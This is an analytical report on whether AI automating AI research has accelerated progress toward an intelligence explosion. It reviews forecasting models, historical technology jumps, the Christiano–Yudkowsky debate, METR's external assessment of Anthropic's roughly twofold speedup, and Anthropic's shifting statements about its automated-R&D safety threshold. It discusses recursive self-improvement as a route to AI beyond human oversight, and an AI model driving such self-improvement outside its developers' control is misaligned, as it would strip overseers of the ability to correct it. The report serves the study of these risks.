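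Eth and Davidson suggest that a laboratory with 30 times better training efficiency could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Repeating this could in principle make training runs very short. Some changes, such as improving the software that lets a model use tools, need no long training run. They therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

Ord doubts that cycles can become arbitrarily short. An agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but he expects the benefit to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A new method of making chips can take decades. He thinks it more plausible that growth would first accelerate as AI took over from people and cycles got shorter, then settle at a fast but constant exponential rate once cycles could shorten no further, and eventually slow as AI approached some limit.

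Burtsev's model has a similar speed limit. If each gain leads to another 1.5 times as large and a cycle takes six months, an initial advantage can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much effort the laboratory adds. Halving the cycle to three months raises the maximum to about fivefold a year.

Progress could be dangerously fast even without an asymptote. Ord gives the example of research that runs ten times as fast as before, which would produce a decade of progress every year without accelerating further. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. If a measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, that pattern could continue forever without an asymptote, so rising growth rates alone don't show that one is coming.

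A test such as the 15 percent threshold is limited because it describes the loop at one moment, while an explosion depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course. The choice of measure also matters. A model's time horizon could become infinite just because it had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

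### Acceleration through better taste

More copies of an AI don't help much if a laboratory can't run more experiments. Better research taste still helps, because it makes each experiment more useful. Unlike hours of work, taste can also keep improving with every new model.

The AI Futures Model, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, uses this effect to estimate how fast progress goes once AI has fully automated coding. In the model, taste improves with general capability, and better taste speeds up the research that produces the next gain in capability. But ideas also get harder to find, which slows research down. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, the result is a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone keep making progress faster.

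Jaffe and Sherburn used TasteVal, their test of how well models design experiments, to see how much the forecast depends on the rate of improvement. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier, their measure of taste, used to double with every 15.7-point gain on the Epoch index. Since December 2025, it has doubled with every 4.6-point gain (95 percent interval 3.1 to 8.8). When they put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. The median date for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

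They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that taste improves as fast relative to general capability in a frontier laboratory as it does on eight problems that need only one chip and give quick, reliable scores. When they hid the scores, the multipliers of an older and a newer model fell by similar proportions. This gives no sign that taste improves more slowly without a score, but the test was very small.

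We can also compare TasteVal with the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues, because both use the same index. A doubling every 4.6 points is a gain of about 16 percent per point, close to what the loop needs. The interval for that estimate runs from 8 to 25 percent, and the older trend gives only about 4.5 percent. But better taste multiplies only the value of experiments. If experiments made up two thirds of research effort, total effort would gain about 11 percent per point, which is again below the threshold.

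The 88 percent estimate is also probably too high if models improve more slowly at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, than at designing experiments. The same is true if further gains require new ideas instead of combinations of known methods.

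## Has AI progress jumped as machines took over more of the research?

AI systems took over much of the routine research work at leading companies during 2025 and 2026, so we can now compare the forecasts with what happened. A jump in progress would be remarkable, because few technologies have ever had one.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched history for sudden advances. The researchers took a measure such as the height of the tallest structure, extended its past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, and counted how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record was worth. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of progress, and five more were worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 beat the trend by at least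 ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear to conclude much from them.

Nuclear weapons are the most familiar of the ten. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The earlier progress amounted to two doublings, and the jump to nuclear weapons added about 11 more, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old exponential rate. If progress had been linear, it would have taken about three million years.

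The bomb is a jump on either curve, but the choice of curve matters for the steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The usual curves put it around 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships had been following an accelerating curve that pointed to an asymptote in the late 1860s, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. Likewise, a very fast year of AI progress would be a departure from exponential growth, but not from a trend whose growth rate was already rising.

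Some jumps come from gradual progress that a measure doesn't register until it passes a threshold. The first aeroplanes flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of the time, but they couldn't cross an ocean. When an aeroplane first flew the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The speed record for Atlantic crossings jumped, although aircraft had been improving steadily for sixteen years. AI that slowly becomes more reliable could cause a similar jump on any measure that counts only finished research projects.

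In other cases the jump started a faster trend. For superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, the highest working temperature rose slowly for 75 years to about 30 degrees above absolute zero. A new family of materials then raised it to about 125 degrees within two years. Grace sees this as a new rate of progress more than a single leap.

The chance of a jump in any particular decade is much lower than fifteen clear jumps in 37 trends might suggest. Grace was looking for jumps, so the trends aren't a random sample of technologies, and several of them cover centuries or millennia.

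### Reasons to think AI might be an exception

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts considers whether AI is more likely than other technologies to jump as it approaches artificial general intelligence, or broadly human-level ability. The group finds none of the arguments that it is convincing, though it treats the question as open. It also calls the base rate of jumps extremely low, but at the time it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, a third of the number Grace later reported.

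One argument for expecting a jump is Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow strong enough to dominate everything else. It would take the argument more seriously if someone modelled the loop with real numbers and found explosive growth. Economists have since built such models, but published estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of the threshold for explosive growth.

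A second argument is that a laboratory with one good automated researcher can quickly run thousands of copies. AI Impacts points out that any software can be copied, and that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already running on many machines. Copying can therefore enlarge an existing jump but not create one. This describes recent AI research fairly well, since each new model has replaced one that was already running in many copies.

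The group also considers the possibility that machines will be far better than people at some skills by the time they can do every part of a job. But a machine can do part of a job while a person does the rest, which is how coding agents entered research laboratories. If companies could only replace a researcher all at once, output might leap on the day they did so.

The argument from evolution is harder to settle. Humans achieve vastly more than other apes despite having split from them recently by evolutionary standards, so a small change in brains may have brought an enormous gain in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering. A developer who had aimed at those skills from the start might have produced a chimpanzee-sized brain somewhat worse at them than ours, with no sudden jump in ability between the two. The group also suggests that people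 may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than individual intelligence.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether AI progress will stay continuous. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says the central issue is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence comes from using intelligence to produce it. He expects a high return and thinks AI could go from modest abilities to far beyond human ones with little warning.

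Christiano also expects AI to improve extremely fast eventually, but he thinks weaker versions will noticeably speed things up first. In his view, a new method usually starts out worse than the old one, improves faster and then overtakes it, so growth picks up without a sudden break. He has guessed that, measured in proportional gains, about 90 percent of progress on problems people care about comes from fairly smooth improvement and 10 percent from big jumps.

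Christiano's critics point to the shift from horses to cars. An investor could have learned nothing about cars from a century of careful horse breeding, and early cars attracted little money because they were bad. Once cars became useful, people invested heavily and the change was fast. Christiano answers that there were plenty of bad cars before there were good ones. Both sides agree about the history but disagree about how much warning it gave.

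Christiano has proposed a test based on world economic output, which currently takes more than 20 years to double. If he is right, output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky thinks AI could become far more capable than people before any such four-year doubling. Neither doubling has happened, so the test has no result yet.

Christiano also gave AI an eight percent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025. The result was about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure, so someone who had thought the two views equally plausible should have moved to about two to one in his favour. That is a small shift, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. The result is also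 evidence about how fast AI learned mathematics, and only weak evidence about whether automated research produces a jump.

### How much research AI does

Nearly every figure for AI's share of AI research comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's code, and the code not credited to Claude includes files that other software generated.

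Code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic introduced a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates each kind of task on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls AI "leading" the work, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than one percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

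IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic got these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then examined how people did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to rate that product's contribution, using records that the public can't check.

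Even accurate ratings could make the change look more abrupt than it was. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the model would have raised them all to that level at once, much as aircraft suddenly entered the record for Atlantic crossings.

A rising share of the work also doesn't prove that research is going faster. If Claude wrote at least 80 percent of the code after Anthropic's output per engineer rose eightfold, the code per engineer from all other sources was at most about 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. That amount could have stayed at its 2024 level or grown, in which case most of Claude's code added to people's work rather than replacing it. Anthropic says some of this work, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup, wouldn't otherwise have been done. Such work raises Claude's share but may do little to bring the next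 model closer.

The tasks that AI takes over may also be the quick ones. If it does 80 of a project's 100 tasks, but those 80 used to take only a fifth of the total time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1.25 times, even if AI does them instantly.

### Capability as the public sees it

On public measures, AI has improved quickly but at a fairly steady rate. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The rate has stayed near that level. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code when the rate rose in 2024, so automated research is unlikely to have caused the increase.

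Progress has been steady since then, but AI may still have contributed to it. A threefold gain in efficiency adds roughly seven points to the index, so gaining 15 points a year requires the equivalent of a tenfold annual increase in training compute, from bigger budgets and better algorithms together. Suppose that ideas are getting harder to find and that, without AI's help, progress would have slowed from 15 points a year to ten. AI that made research 1.5 times as productive would have kept it at 15, and its contribution wouldn't be visible in the curve.

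We would need to compare actual progress with the progress laboratories would have made without AI, which nobody can observe. Staff and computing power have also grown quickly throughout. That growth could have kept the rate of progress steady without AI, and it makes it hard to credit AI when progress does speed up.

Time horizons appear to show a clearer acceleration. Anthropic says they used to double every seven months and now double roughly every four, but its three example models don't show this by themselves. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. That is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. The examples don't prove a slowdown either, because Opus 3 was a low starting point. GPT-4 had already reached four minutes in 2023.

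Whether a new model appears to be a jump can also depend on the success rate METR requires. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record in December 2025, with a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. But its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

Since the spring of 2026, this measure has been of little use for the strongest models. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few tasks longer than that. For the same reason, it could hardly tell whether later models were much better or only slightly better.

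### What METR found inside Anthropic

Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. METR got a rare look at some of these when Anthropic gave it access to internal data for 11 weeks, from August to late October 2026. It published the results that November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which METR could extend with the scores of unreleased models. Rodriguez describes the result as a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Three of the models on the line are better than any public model. The most recent finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express.

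METR concluded that, at least on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The estimate depends heavily on which models and tests it includes.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
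| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

The figures from the system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about each new model, are self-reported. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's estimates for the other methods of analysis and for models from several companies.

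A year at twice the old speed would put Anthropic about one year ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts counts a jump only when progress gets at least ten years ahead of trend, so even by METR's main estimate, progress has sped up but not jumped. If the pace stayed doubled, the lead would reach ten years in about 2035.

The bend itself isn't certain. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI tends to improve fastest on those. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like an acceleration. Similarly, Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2024 and caught up since. That would bend its own curve more than the whole field's, and could explain the lower figure for several companies together.

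On the other side, models' skill at designing experiments in TasteVal also began to improve much faster around the end of 2025. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer, unreleased models continue this steeper line, which is hard to explain with a single step up at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The results from public models alone could still be explained that way.

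### Whether AI caused the speedup

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The timing is a reason for some caution about this figure. Anthropic's curve bent around October 2025, but Claude still led less than one percent of the company's research in February 2026, so its later rise to 26 percent can't have caused the bend. Claude was already helping people with their work by late 2025, so AI could have contributed without leading the research, though Lorica notes that METR itself thinks other causes probably mattered more at that time.

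If the 80 percent figure is right, AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress. Suppose the pace has gone from one unit a year to two, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Without AI the pace would now be 1.2 units a year, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. At the top of METR's range, where the pace has tripled, AI would have multiplied it by about 2.1. At the bottom of the range, AI would have multiplied it by only 1.2.

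AI's effect on algorithms alone would have to be larger than its effect on total progress. If growing compute used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and still supplies the same amount, progress from algorithms must have tripled for the total to double.

Readers can't check how METR reached the 80 percent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He agrees with many of its conclusions and says AI is speeding up the company's research, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much. METR writes that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations,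 so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls in October, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse. Earlier METR research also found that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

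The figure of 12 wouldn't contradict a doubling even if it were accurate. By Amdahl's law, making 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole about twice as fast.

### Anthropic's changing verdict

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for such a jump, which is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its models hadn't reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

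*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position then shifted within weeks. Anthropic first told investors in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model hadn't met the threshold, though it was unsure. In a revised prospectus on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

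Zinner points out that these statements can all be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where research is heading. The November decision is therefore a forecast and adds no measurement to METR's. It may be a sensible basis for safety precautions, which have to be ready before the acceleration arrives. The card and METR's range are better evidence on whether AI has already doubled the pace, though METR's range includes both yes and no.

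Amodei made a broader claim in September, when he wrote that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry. He and McCandlish see data that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to present their company as a leader. METR's work supports what they say about the direction of change at one company. No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Sceptics and believers

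Two months before METR's report appeared, Naam reached a very different conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a smaller gap. In their estimate, research productivity rises about nine percent per index point, and the loop would need 15 percent to sustain itself.

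According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. He argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research at OpenAI, that each gain in capability should bring a smaller speedup than the last, and that faster progress would need exponentially more money and compute.

METR's findings weaken only the last of Naam's points, which he based on public data that still show steady progress on the Epoch index. His other points are about whether an acceleration can sustain itself, and a company could double its pace for a year or two and still run into diminishing returns. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

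The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but argue that each unit of it now costs more. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is consistent with AI making researchers more productive while companies still have to spend heavily to keep up the pace. It gives less support to the idea that the self-improvement loop will soon run on its own.

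Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects AI progress to jump. He compares AI research with mathematics, where he says models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks that in both fields, enormous persistence can produce many small advances that people haven't had time to make. The comparison is weakest for new architectures, because nobody can check them as quickly as a proof.

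Forecasters who expected rapid automation have also had to revise their views, towards both slower and faster progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they estimated that actual progress had been about two thirds as fast as in the scenario. By November 2026, thezvi wrote that METR's twofold speedup was several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who had compared the fast and slow companies, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

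The first of these two verdicts on *AI 2027* combines many separate predictions, including benchmark scores, while the second covers only the speed of research. The scenario's figure for that speed also compares algorithmic progress with and without AI's help, whereas METR's compares Anthropic's total progress with its past progress. thezvi goes further and says a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.
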